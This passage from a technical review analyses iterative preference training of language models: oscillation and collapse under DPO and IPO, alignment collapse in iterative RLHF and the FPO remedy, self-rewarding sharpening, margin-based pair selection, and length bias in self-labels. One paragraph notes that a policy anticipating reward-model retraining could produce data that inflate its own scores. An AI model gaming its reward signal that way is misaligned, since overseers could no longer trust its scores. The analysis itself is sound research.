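Chen, He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When preferences form a consistent order and certain other conditions hold, shifting the sample toward better answers strengthens the policy's preferences among the good ones. A policy shifts its own data in this way as it improves.

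DPO would give the same policy in all three rows, because the preferences in this example follow the Bradley-Terry model. For DPO, the proof covers only small changes in sampling and a weighted average of the gaps between answers. Sampling the worst answer more often, or sampling the answers more evenly, reduces that average. The result is approximate and assumes the gaps are already large, so it is weaker evidence about DPO than the exact formula is about IPO.

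### Rounds that oscillate, collapse or settle

To model repeated training, Chen, He and colleagues use two settings. The number λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The number α determines how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that the developer replaces every round. For IPO, each round gives

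log π_next(y) = α log π_now(y) + (1 − α) log π₀(y) + w(y)/β + constant

For DPO, the fitted reward takes the place of w(y).

Oscillation can occur when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. People may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone. If the policy leans toward B, then A wins more often and becomes more common, which helps C, and so on. Suppose each answer beats the next with probability ½ + a. Starting near an even split, the IPO policy keeps circling instead of settling if

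α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

For DPO, the second term is 16 times larger. When win rates are 70%, the reference is fixed and all answers come from the current policy, IPO oscillates if β is below 0.12, and DPO oscillates if β is below 0.46. At β = 0.1, taking half the answers from a fixed source would stabilize IPO but not DPO. If the reference follows the policy completely, both oscillate at any β.

Collapse occurs under the opposite condition, when better answers do at least as well as worse ones against every opponent. Suppose A's win rate stays 0.2 above B's and β = 0.1. One round of IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7. With a fixed reference, further rounds don't change the odds. With α = 0.5, the odds level off at about 55 (e⁴) times their original value. With α = 1, every round multiplies them by about 7 again, and the policy ends up giving only one answer.

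The moving reference alone is enough to cause this. Even if every sampled answer came from a fixed source, α = 1 would add the same advantage again each round. When iterative DPO updates its reference, as it commonly does, it counts similar evidence repeatedly, and the effective KL penalty against the original model weakens each round.

This collapse differs from the winner's curse because the surviving answer is the one that judges prefer. However, the policy produces less diverse answers, so its training data covers fewer of the alternatives. The mathematical model assumes unlimited labels, which makes every fitted win rate exact. With limited labels, an early error could concentrate the policy on the wrong answer before judges have seen enough of the alternatives.

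A strong enough penalty guarantees that the policy settles. For IPO in the rock-paper-scissors example, β above 0.17 is sufficient with a fixed reference. The guarantee for DPO is much weaker because it depends on the square of the probability of the fixed source's least likely answer. If that probability is 1%, β must be at least 40,000 times λ to meet the condition. A language model's individual answers are far rarer than that, so the guarantee isn't useful for language models.

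Simulations with ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human feedback, agree with the theory. For each pair among four answers to a prompt, Chen, He and colleagues picked one rated quality at random and converted the difference in its ratings into a preference probability. This gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order. Larger α or a weaker penalty produced stronger oscillation in the cyclic sets and more concentrated policies in the ordered ones. The simulations apply the update formula to four fixed answers and don't train a language model. Picking the quality separately for each pair may create cycles that a real judge's preferences would not have.

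*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) also analyzes repeated training on selected outputs, with a DPO-style objective and raters who disagree. It derives exact long-run policies for three of four combinations of settings and identifies when stability requires mixing in the reference policy.

### Alignment collapse

In RLHF, a separate reward model is trained on the judge's preferences and then scores the policy's answers. Developers often retrain it on the policy's latest answers, so the policy affects the scores it will later receive. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that standard training leaves out this effect.

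They treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the new data. A change to the policy then alters its average score in two ways. It changes which answers the policy gives, and it changes the reward model that will score them. Standard training follows the first effect and treats the reward model as fixed. Including the second is equivalent to training on an effective reward:

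current score + steering term

The steering term estimates how much the policy's average score would change if the reward model trained on one more copy of the answer.

Without this term, the policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other answers whose scores are unreliable. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

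Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the score. The exact term requires inverting a huge matrix, so they instead ask how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. When the judge gives each answer a numerical value, the correction is

−(score − true reward) × sensitivity

where the sensitivity measures how strongly training on the answer moves its score. Suppose one answer has a score of 5 but a true reward of 3, and another has a score and true reward of 4.5. With a sensitivity of 1 and a correction strength of 0.5, the effective reward of the overrated answer falls to 4, so the policy now favors the other one.

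The approximation may be safer than the exact term. A policy that anticipates retraining could also gain by producing data that raise the reward model's scores for its other answers, whether or not those answers are good. The approximation removes this incentive because it includes only an answer's effect on its own score. But it also requires the true reward, which developers lack. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a "lookahead" version that estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update.

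#### When retraining fails to correct the scores

In a simulation, the policy chose a point in a 10-dimensional space where the true reward peaked at one location. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent examples. Standard training at first approached the peak but then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true reward reached it.

Two changes largely fixed standard training without a steering term. One was widening the reward model's two layers from 32 units to 256. The other was keeping all past data, although raising the number of stored examples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help. These changes meet the two conditions from the likelihood argument, that the model can fit the preferences and that the data keep covering the alternatives. Alignment collapse in this simulation seems to come from violating those conditions, so it isn't an unavoidable result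 of letting a policy generate its own data.

Gauthier and colleagues exactly solve a simplified case that shows how lost coverage can make an error permanent. The reward model is linear, so it always favors moving in one direction, and the policy moves as far in that direction as the penalty allows. The new data all lie on a single line, so retraining changes the strength of the preference but not its direction. The policy overshoots the best point on the line, so it misses the true optimum even if the line passes through it.

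#### The test on Llama-3.2-1B

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and a reward model in which only the final layer could change. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, the selection score chose one, and the policy trained on it. A second, fixed copy of the Llama model supplied the preference labels. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained models' answers on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

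| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the judge's preferences vs. standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the judge's preferences vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version that queried the judge about every candidate had the larger gain, but standard training queried it only about the chosen answer, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information. The judge also used an unusual standard. It preferred whichever answer the fixed Llama model assigned a higher probability per token, up to a limit, so following the judge closely would keep the policy near its starting point.

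The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. The one-sided p-value is 0.03 (about 0.06 two-sided), and each method had only one training run. The lookahead estimate got the direction of the reward model's error right for 93% of candidates. But none of the comparisons includes the model before training, so they don't show that standard training made its answers worse.

FPO also depends on outside labels. For pairs, its correction is proportional to p − σ(m), the label's probability minus the model's. The correction is zero when the model supplies its own soft labels, because the two probabilities are equal, but with hard self-labels it is positive for whichever answer the model already prefers, so it would reward the errors it is meant to prevent. Gauthier and colleagues leave self-rewarding models to future work.

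### Guarantees for models that reward themselves

Other theoretical work is more favorable to self-labels. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes self-training as sharpening, in which a model learns to favor answers it already rates highly. Even the simplest score, an answer's log-probability under the model, gave better results on a range of reasoning tasks than greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step.

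Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds. The score is again log π(y|x), and each round's reference is the current policy. Substituting this score into the formula for the best policy gives

π_next(y|x) ∝ π_now(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

When β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results so they add up to one. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, one round changes these to 46%, 36% and 18%. After five rounds, the model gives the first answer 99% of the time, whether or not that answer is correct.

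The guarantee concerns how often the trained model is still undecided. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the model gives its own most likely answer with a probability of 1 − δ or less. With n pairs per round, the failure rate after T rounds is, with high probability, at most about

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, so it is large for an undecided model. The bound assumes that the model class contains the ideal policy. It also assumes that in every round and for every prompt, the top answer has a probability of at least c and leads the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability.

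Fu and colleagues prove that, in a single round, some problems have a failure rate of at least about √(κ₀/n), whatever the algorithm. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially in the bound for repeated rounds. They conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model.

Much of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. The minimum confidence c applies to the starting model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is never larger than the one that remains, so removing it improves the bound by at most a factor of two. The remaining term can be very large for long answers. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 1 in 38,000. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, each round would need about 15 million pairs before the bound ruled out failure on every prompt.

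The bigger limitation is the definition of success, since a model that confidently gives wrong answers satisfies the guarantee. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds aren't meant to match an external preference. Whether sharpening helps depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time on every prompt. On 70% of prompts this is its most likely answer, and on the other 30% a wrong answer is slightly more likely. Full sharpening raises overall accuracy from 40% to 70%, but accuracy on the other 30% of prompts falls to zero. On those prompts, the model no longer produces the correct answers that a judge could have used to fix the problem.

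*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) measures this danger in reinforcement learning where a model rewards itself. If the reward goes to the most common answer and that answer is wrong, samples that give it are wrongly rewarded and correct samples wrongly go unrewarded. If 60% of samples share a wrong answer and 20% are correct, 80% of the rewards are wrong. Stronger agreement on a wrong answer therefore makes the training signal worse. On arithmetic problems, such rewards became less accurate during training, mostly because wrong answers were rewarded.

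The guarantee doesn't directly cover self-labeled DPO, which scores answers by the implicit reward and usually records only which answer scored higher. The implicit reward measures how much preference training has changed an answer's probability, while log-probability mostly reflects how common the answer's wording is. If the implicit reward is measured against the original model π₀, the same update gives π_next ∝ π_now²/π₀, which again doubles every margin each round. This amplifies whatever the model learned from the earlier outside labels, including its errors in generalizing from them.

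## Experiments in which the implicit reward chooses the pairs to be labeled

When an outside judge supplies the labels, choosing pairs by their reward margin doesn't by itself bias the DPO loss. Experiments since 2024 have given conflicting results on whether it produces a better model than choosing pairs at random, and on whether the judge should label the pairs with the largest margins or the smallest.

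### Large margins and a few hundred labels

Muldrew and colleagues tested their large-margin rule on two tasks. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to complete film reviews from the IMDB dataset positively, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In each round, GPT-4 labeled the 128 pairs with the largest margins, out of 4,000 for IMDB and 2,048 for TL;DR. GPT-4 also judged the trained models on 1,024 test prompts, comparing their reviews with the original model's and their summaries with human-written ones.

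| Task and total labels | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 128 | 67% | 68% |
| IMDB, 256 | 76% | 82% |
| IMDB, 512 | 84% | 87% |
| IMDB, 768 | 88% | 90% |
| TL;DR, 128 | 51% | 52% |
| TL;DR, 256 | 55% | 56% |
| TL;DR, 384 | 55% | 58% |
| TL;DR, 512 | 56% | 60% |

These are averages over nine random seeds, with standard errors of 0.3 to 1.2 points, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The rule makes no real difference in the first round because the policy still equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and there are no margins to rank.

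Muldrew and colleagues also examined the pairs the rule had selected, converting the margins into predicted probabilities and comparing these with GPT-4's labels. The large-margin batches contained many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, which supports their explanation that such mistakes teach the model most.

They limit feedback by resetting the weights each round and retraining on all past labels. An error in the score can still influence which answers and pairs enter the dataset, but it doesn't persist in the weights, and the older labels still help correct it. In a smaller test on IMDB with three seeds, they skipped the reset and made a single update on each new batch. Pairs with large margins still clearly beat random pairs, but a short test of a small model is weak evidence about whether errors build up over longer training.

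### Newer models and stronger judges

Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, which they trained for 625 steps without resets. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5, and included Skywork, a strong reward model, and Beaver, which specializes in safety. Oh and colleagues ran three seeds for each combination of task, judge and model, and measured each model's win rate against its starting version.

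Active selection, which chose uncertain prompts and then pairs with large margins, had no consistent advantage over random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. When GPT-5 judged instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B reached a win rate of 54.7% with random pairs but 49.0% with active selection, no better than when it started. Each cycle of labeling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

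Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. Their experiments also differ from the 2024 ones in the number of labels, the judges and the lack of resets, so they don't isolate model strength as the cause.

### Win rates that hide a collapse

Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and the model with the higher win rate sometimes lost more accuracy. On the harmlessness task with DeBERTa as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained on random pairs reached a win rate of 97.9%, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. With active selection, its win rate was 96.7% and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

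The accuracy loss was larger with random pairs, so selecting by margin can't be its main cause. The judge is a more likely cause, because the same model lost no accuracy on this task when trained on random pairs with any of the other three judges. The task matters too. On helpfulness, with DeBERTa as the judge, models trained on random pairs had win rates of 89% to 96%, and their accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

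In an extreme case, Gemma-2B trained with Beaver as the judge gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. Labels from an outside judge can correct only the mistakes that the judge detects.

Active selection may have prevented some collapses. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. However, the standard deviation for random pairs with Beaver was 15.9 points, about what you would see if one run lost 28 points and two lost almost nothing.

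Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B trained for instruction following with DeBERTa, random pairs caused no loss. The evidence for a protective effect is weak because there were only three runs per combination. Oh and colleagues consider it a niche benefit that doesn't justify the extra computing time by default.

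### The case for small margins

The opposite rule also has experimental support. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, started with a Llama-3-8B model they had already trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, and PairRM, a separate reward model, labeled the selected pairs. PairRM and GPT-4 then each compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0.

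For each prompt, Yang and colleagues chose one of the 28 possible pairs. Choosing the pair with the smallest margin worked better than choosing at random, and choosing the one with the largest margin worked worse. The order was the same when they ranked pairs across prompts. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the trained model worse, even though an outside judge had labeled them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to pairs it was already confident about.

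In a longer test with three rounds of 5,000 labels, small-margin selection improved the model in every round. Random selection improved it for one or two rounds, then performance fell. Iterative DPO can therefore deteriorate without selection by margin, even with outside labels.

Yang and colleagues think Muldrew and colleagues got a different result because their models had no preference training at the start and they collected very few labels, so large corrections could help. In the later study, the score already contained useful information. It agreed with PairRM on 61% to 63% of the pairs selected for large margins and 54% to 55% of those selected for small ones.

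### When a confident mistake is worth looking for

The gradient argument for large margins depends on how often the score is wrong. Suppose the score favors one answer by a margin m, and the judge agrees with probability p. The label's weight in training is 1 − σ(m) if the judge agrees and σ(m) if not, so its average is

p(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − p)σ(m)

A near-tie gets a weight of about 0.5 whichever answer the judge prefers. Pairs with larger margins get heavier weights on average only when the score orders most of them incorrectly.

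The table also gives the gradient from the previous section, σ(m) − p, as the average push against the score, because the average weight doesn't show whether the updates push in a consistent direction.

| Margin | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Average weight | Average push against the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 63% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
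| 3 | 95% | 40% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Labels for large-margin pairs mostly confirm the model's predictions if those are accurate, and consistently shrink its margins if the score is overconfident. In the third row, the labels still wouldn't reverse the model's ranking, because the judge agrees with it more often than not.

Near-ties in score can be informative even when the average push is zero. In the earlier example with 16 answers, where true rewards and errors vary equally, two answers with the same score still differ in true reward by about 0.8 on average, and the judge's label helps to show which is better.

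Choosing pairs with large margins sometimes helps only at the beginning. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in repeated rounds of 50 labels, with public reward models as the judges. The rule did well on Gemma-2B. On Llama-2-7B, it did well in the first round but later fell behind, and overall it was worse than random selection. As a partial explanation, they suggest that large margins reveal many mistakes at first, but as the implicit reward improves, the rule increasingly selects pairs that the model already orders correctly. They measured the quality of the answers, not the share of selected pairs that the implicit reward had ordered incorrectly.

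### Filtering pairs whose labels are already known

The filter that Qi and colleagues propose selects the pairs with the smallest reward gaps and counts negative gaps as the smallest, so it can select pairs that the scoring model misorders by a wide margin instead of near-ties. If the model misorders 30% of the labeled pairs, the selected tenth consists entirely of the third of those misordered pairs with the widest margins.

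In their theoretical argument, they assume that gaps are zero or positive, so the gradient weight is greatest near zero, and they treat negative gaps as undesirable. But the filter doesn't exclude negative gaps, so the argument doesn't cover every pair it can select.

Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on subsets of four datasets. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SDPO is an earlier filter that favors large margins and low uncertainty in a reward model.

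| Dataset | Random tenth | Tenth with smallest gaps | Tenth chosen by SDPO | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps beat random selection by about 1 point on each dataset, while SDPO never did better than random. This is evidence against keeping pairs that the score already orders correctly by a wide margin. It doesn't show that near-ties are better than pairs the score orders wrongly by a wide margin, because the filter doesn't separate the two.

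Narrowing the selection further can reduce accuracy. Reward models trained on the 5% of SHP pairs with the smallest gaps reached 62.8% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the smallest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. The 5% subset may have been too small. The most extreme disagreements may also include more mislabeled pairs.

Qi and colleagues found that the choice of scoring model made little difference. When they selected data with scores from three families of models, the resulting reward models were 74.9% to 75.9% accurate, compared with 71.9% for random selection. A developer may therefore not need scores from the model being trained. But Lin and colleagues found that the best data can differ between models. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different examples and then trained both on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate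 for one copy and the worst for the other.

### Uncertainty about the margin itself

Ranking pairs by margin ignores how accurately the model has estimated each margin. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) instead chooses pairs whose order is still in doubt. For each pair, it subtracts the absolute value of the estimated margin from the estimate's possible error, then labels the pair with the highest result. The numbers below are made up.

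| Pair | Estimated margin | Possible error | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 |

The large-margin rule would send A to the judge and the small-margin rule would send B, but only C could plausibly have the opposite order.

Zhao and Jun's method can need far fewer labels than a method that tries to reduce the greatest uncertainty. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of pair, one with a true margin of 0.1 and the rest with a true margin of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the method that targets uncertainty needs about 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels, because it keeps labeling pairs whose order is already clear. Zhao and Jun's method needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

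They tested it on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, training only a linear reward layer on top of a fixed Gemma 2 model. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins started slowly but eventually came close. But on artificial data, the small-margin rule did much worse than every other method, including random selection. It used most of its labels on a group of similar, nearly tied pairs and left many easier pairs uncertain.

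These experiments use a separate reward layer and existing answers, so they test how to choose pairs but not the full feedback loop, in which the selected labels would change the answers a policy generates. The version of the method with a guarantee needs extra labels, because it first chooses pairs adaptively, then collects new labels for all of them and fits the final model only to the new labels. Relabeling would add little if the judge nearly always gave a pair the same label both times, as GPT-4 did for Muldrew and colleagues.

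Lin and colleagues' method, ActiveDPO, uses gradients to estimate uncertainty for a whole language model. It calculates how training on a pair would change the margin between its answers, and favors pairs that would move the weights in directions that earlier labels haven't covered. Under certain assumptions, the uncertainty estimate bounds the error in the margin for very wide, simple networks, but Lin and colleagues haven't proved this for the transformers that language models use. To make the calculation practical, they use a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

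ActiveDPO generally produced answers with higher rewards than random selection or the large-margin rule, though Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. ActiveDPO doesn't use the size of the margin, so unlike the large-margin rule, it doesn't directly favor pairs with overestimated margins.

A better score is only an intermediate goal. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) examines which pairs would most improve the final policy on a fixed labeling budget. It proposes generating many answers to each prompt, optimizing the distribution from which pairs are drawn, and then training with DPO on a labeled sample.

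### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how much the implicit reward overstates the margins of the pairs it selects. That would require comparing the average predicted agreement to the judge's actual agreement, both on those pairs and on random pairs from the same round. Repeating the comparison in later rounds would show whether training corrects or increases the overstatement.

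Muldrew and colleagues come closest to measuring how much predicted agreement differs from actual agreement. Their plot of predicted probabilities shows confident mistakes, but even an accurate score would produce some of those, and they don't report the average difference.

Yang and colleagues treat the margin as a measure of uncertainty partly because earlier research had found that preference models' predicted probabilities roughly matched their accuracy. That research studied separate preference models, not implicit rewards on pairs selected for their margins. The implicit reward may be overconfident in Yang and colleagues' experiments. When they selected for large margins both within and across prompts, the average margin was 21.5, apparently before multiplication by β. With their β of 0.1, that implies about 90% agreement. Actual agreement was 63%, though this was for pairs selected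 for large margins only within prompts.

These figures describe different sets of pairs, so the gap between them doesn't measure overstatement. An agreement rate of 63% would match a margin of about 5 before multiplication by β. If the typical margin among the selected pairs was much larger, the score was overconfident about them.

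## Experiments in which the implicit reward supplies the labels

Self-labels ignore the size of the margin, so the harm depends on how often the score orders answers wrongly and whether training on wrong labels leads to more of them. Even without feedback, ordinary label noise, such as a steady 30% of labels being wrong in no particular direction, slows learning and may make the model stop improving sooner. In a feedback loop, training on one round's wrong labels makes the next round's labels worse.

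### How often the implicit reward is right

In their work on bootstrapping with implicit rewards, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of scoring 500 pairs of answers from Zephyr-7B, a model already trained with DPO. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice in 69.8% of the pairs. A separate reward model with the same starting point and training data matched it in 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs matched it in 65.6%.

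The test probably favored the implicit reward. The pairs apparently came from the first round of self-labeling, which paired the answers that the implicit reward scored highest and lowest out of 16. Choosing pairs this way makes the score used to choose them look more accurate than an equally good score. In the earlier 16-answer example, the score orders its own top-bottom pairs correctly 99% of the time, but a second score with independent errors of the same size would order only about 92% of them correctly. The 69.8% result is also less impressive than it looks, because top-bottom pairs are easier to order than random ones. If the errors are normally distributed and GPT-4o's preferences stand in for true reward, a score that orders 70% of top-bottom pairs correctly would order only about 57% of random pairs correctly.

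Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that separate reward models usually order more labeled pairs correctly than implicit reward models do. They trained both kinds of model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss.

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
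|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | A different math dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. To see why in a simplified case, suppose every answer is a single token and training changes only the model's last layer. That layer has a separate set of weights u for each token and multiplies it by h, a list of numbers that represents the prompt. The difference in log-probability between tokens a and b is (u_a − u_b) · h. The DPO loss involves only the tokens in the training pairs, so training changes only their weights. For two tokens that never appeared in training, the difference stays the same as in the reference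 policy. Their reward margin is therefore always zero, so the implicit reward can't be used to rank them.

A separate reward model scores every answer by applying the same weights to a joint representation of the prompt and answer. If "yes" and "sure" have similar representations, learning that "yes" is good also raises the score of "sure."

With longer answers, the implicit reward can even favor the wrong answer when the answers are paraphrased, because raising the probability of one word can lower that of another word that would fit in the same place. Razin and colleagues trained four models to favor answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four hand-written versions of each. The implicit rewards and the separate reward models both reached 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit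 rewards were only about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can be accurate without the model learning to write good answers. This counts against another possible explanation, that an implicit reward has a harder task because the same model must learn to do both. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, a model needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). For δ = 1 and β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so an answer that started at one in a trillion remains extremely rare. In an experiment, the implicit reward learned to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It was right in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model never wrote such a route.

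These findings don't necessarily conflict with the 69.8%, because the two teams tested different pairs and Chen and colleagues argue only that the implicit reward is accurate on its own model's answers. But the 2026 work on preference distillation, described earlier, found that a separate preference model was more accurate on model-generated answers too. The selection of the 500 pairs may therefore account for much of the implicit reward's lead.

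If the score overrates a phrase wherever it appears, this dependence on wording could also cause a consistent error in self-labels, like the length bonus in the earlier example.

### Two good rounds and a bad one

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr and Llama 3 models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. In each round, their method, DICE, labels the best and worst of 16 answers by implicit reward minus a length penalty, then runs DPO for 300 steps. The original UltraFeedback pairs made up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3.

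The implicit reward compares the latest policy with the previous round's. In the first round, it measures what the model learned from UltraFeedback. In the second, it measures only what changed in the first round, when the model itself supplied many or most of the labels. A mistake in one round can therefore directly affect the next round's labels.

The table compares DICE with prompting the model to grade its own answers and with training it for longer on the original pairs. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

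| Model and source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, implicit reward | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Zephyr-7B, own grades | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Zephyr-7B, original pairs | 12.69% | 13.40% | 4.96% | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B, implicit reward | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama-3-8B, own grades | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
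| Llama-3-8B, original pairs | 18.20% | 20.22% | 21.04% | not tested |

Two rounds of self-labeling added 8 to 9 points, so a score that is often wrong can still improve a model. Part of the gain might come from tuning, since Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval results to choose β and the share of original pairs. As a check, they chose the share on AlpacaEval and tested it on Arena-Hard, then did the reverse, and the same share worked best both times. On Arena-Hard, the two rounds raised Zephyr's score from 10.2 to 18.5 and Llama's from 22.3 to 39.1.

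The third round erased most of the gains. Chen and colleagues report no continuous improvement beyond three iterations, but they count the initial DPO training as an iteration, so the decline came in the third round of self-labels. The decline could reflect a feedback loop, but there are other explanations. Every round reused the same prompts, and Chen and colleagues suggest that new ones might help. Zephyr also fell well below its starting point after two rounds on the original pairs, which contain no self-labels, so repeated training can evidently make a model worse without such a loop.

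Mixing in the original pairs helped only a little. Zephyr's best win rate rose from 18.9% with self-labels alone to 20.7% when half the pairs were original. Llama's rose from 26.9% to 27.6% when a tenth were original, but larger shares lowered it, to 22.5% with only original pairs. UltraFeedback's labels may be more reliable, but its answers come from other models, so they are less informative about the current policy's mistakes.

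### Why self-labels favor long answers

Without the length penalty, the winning answers in DICE's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. In UltraFeedback, winning and losing answers are about the same length, so the model can't simply have copied a large difference from its training data.

Part of the bias arises because the implicit reward is β times the sum of log(π/π₀) over all the tokens in an answer. At each position, the average of log(π/π₀) over the tokens the policy might sample is a KL divergence, which is never negative. A policy's own answers therefore tend to score higher as they get longer, whether or not they get better. If the average gain is 0.02 per token, the sum for a 500-token answer is 4 higher than for a 300-token answer. With β = 0.1, the longer answer's implicit reward is 0.4 higher.

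Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one makes the difference in length larger. Among 16 answers, the score gap between the top and the bottom is about three times the gap in a random pair. If length rises in proportion to score, the length gap grows by the same factor, so random pairs would differ by roughly 330 characters.

Chen and colleagues subtract a fixed amount per character from the implicit reward, and adjust that amount until the chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same average length. The table shows results for Zephyr after one round of training on pairs it labeled itself, without any of the original pairs.

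| Length penalty | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-labeling | 10.7% | 12.7% | not reported |
| None | 15.4% | 13.3% | 2,570 characters |
| Adjusted to equalize lengths | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2,109 characters |
| Twice that amount | 9.1% | 14.4% | 876 characters |

Without the length penalty, DICE's raw win rate rose by almost 5 points but its length-adjusted rate rose by less than 1, so most of the apparent progress came from longer answers. DICE's success depends heavily on an assumption that the penalty adds and the implicit reward lacks, which is that better answers shouldn't be much longer on average.

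Length bias is the error in DICE that best fits a feedback loop, because it consistently favors longer answers and training can pass it on to the policy. Training on long winners makes the policy write longer answers, and the score then picks the next winners from those answers. But this experiment covers only one round without the length penalty, so it doesn't show the bias growing from round to round.

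### Overconfident labels

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran self-labeling for longer. They argue that the main problem is the certainty of the labels. When two answers are about equally good, a hard label still marks one as better, and training then widens a difference that may not exist. This matches the gradient of a hard self-label, which pushes the difference away from zero.

The experiments began with Llama 3 and Llama 2 models fine-tuned on about 3,400 human-written examples. In each round, the model wrote five answers per prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards were labeled best and worst. Unlike the models in DICE, these had not been trained with DPO on outside preferences as part of the experiment. The first labels therefore reflected how fine-tuning on the examples had changed each answer's probability, which is a weak guide to quality.

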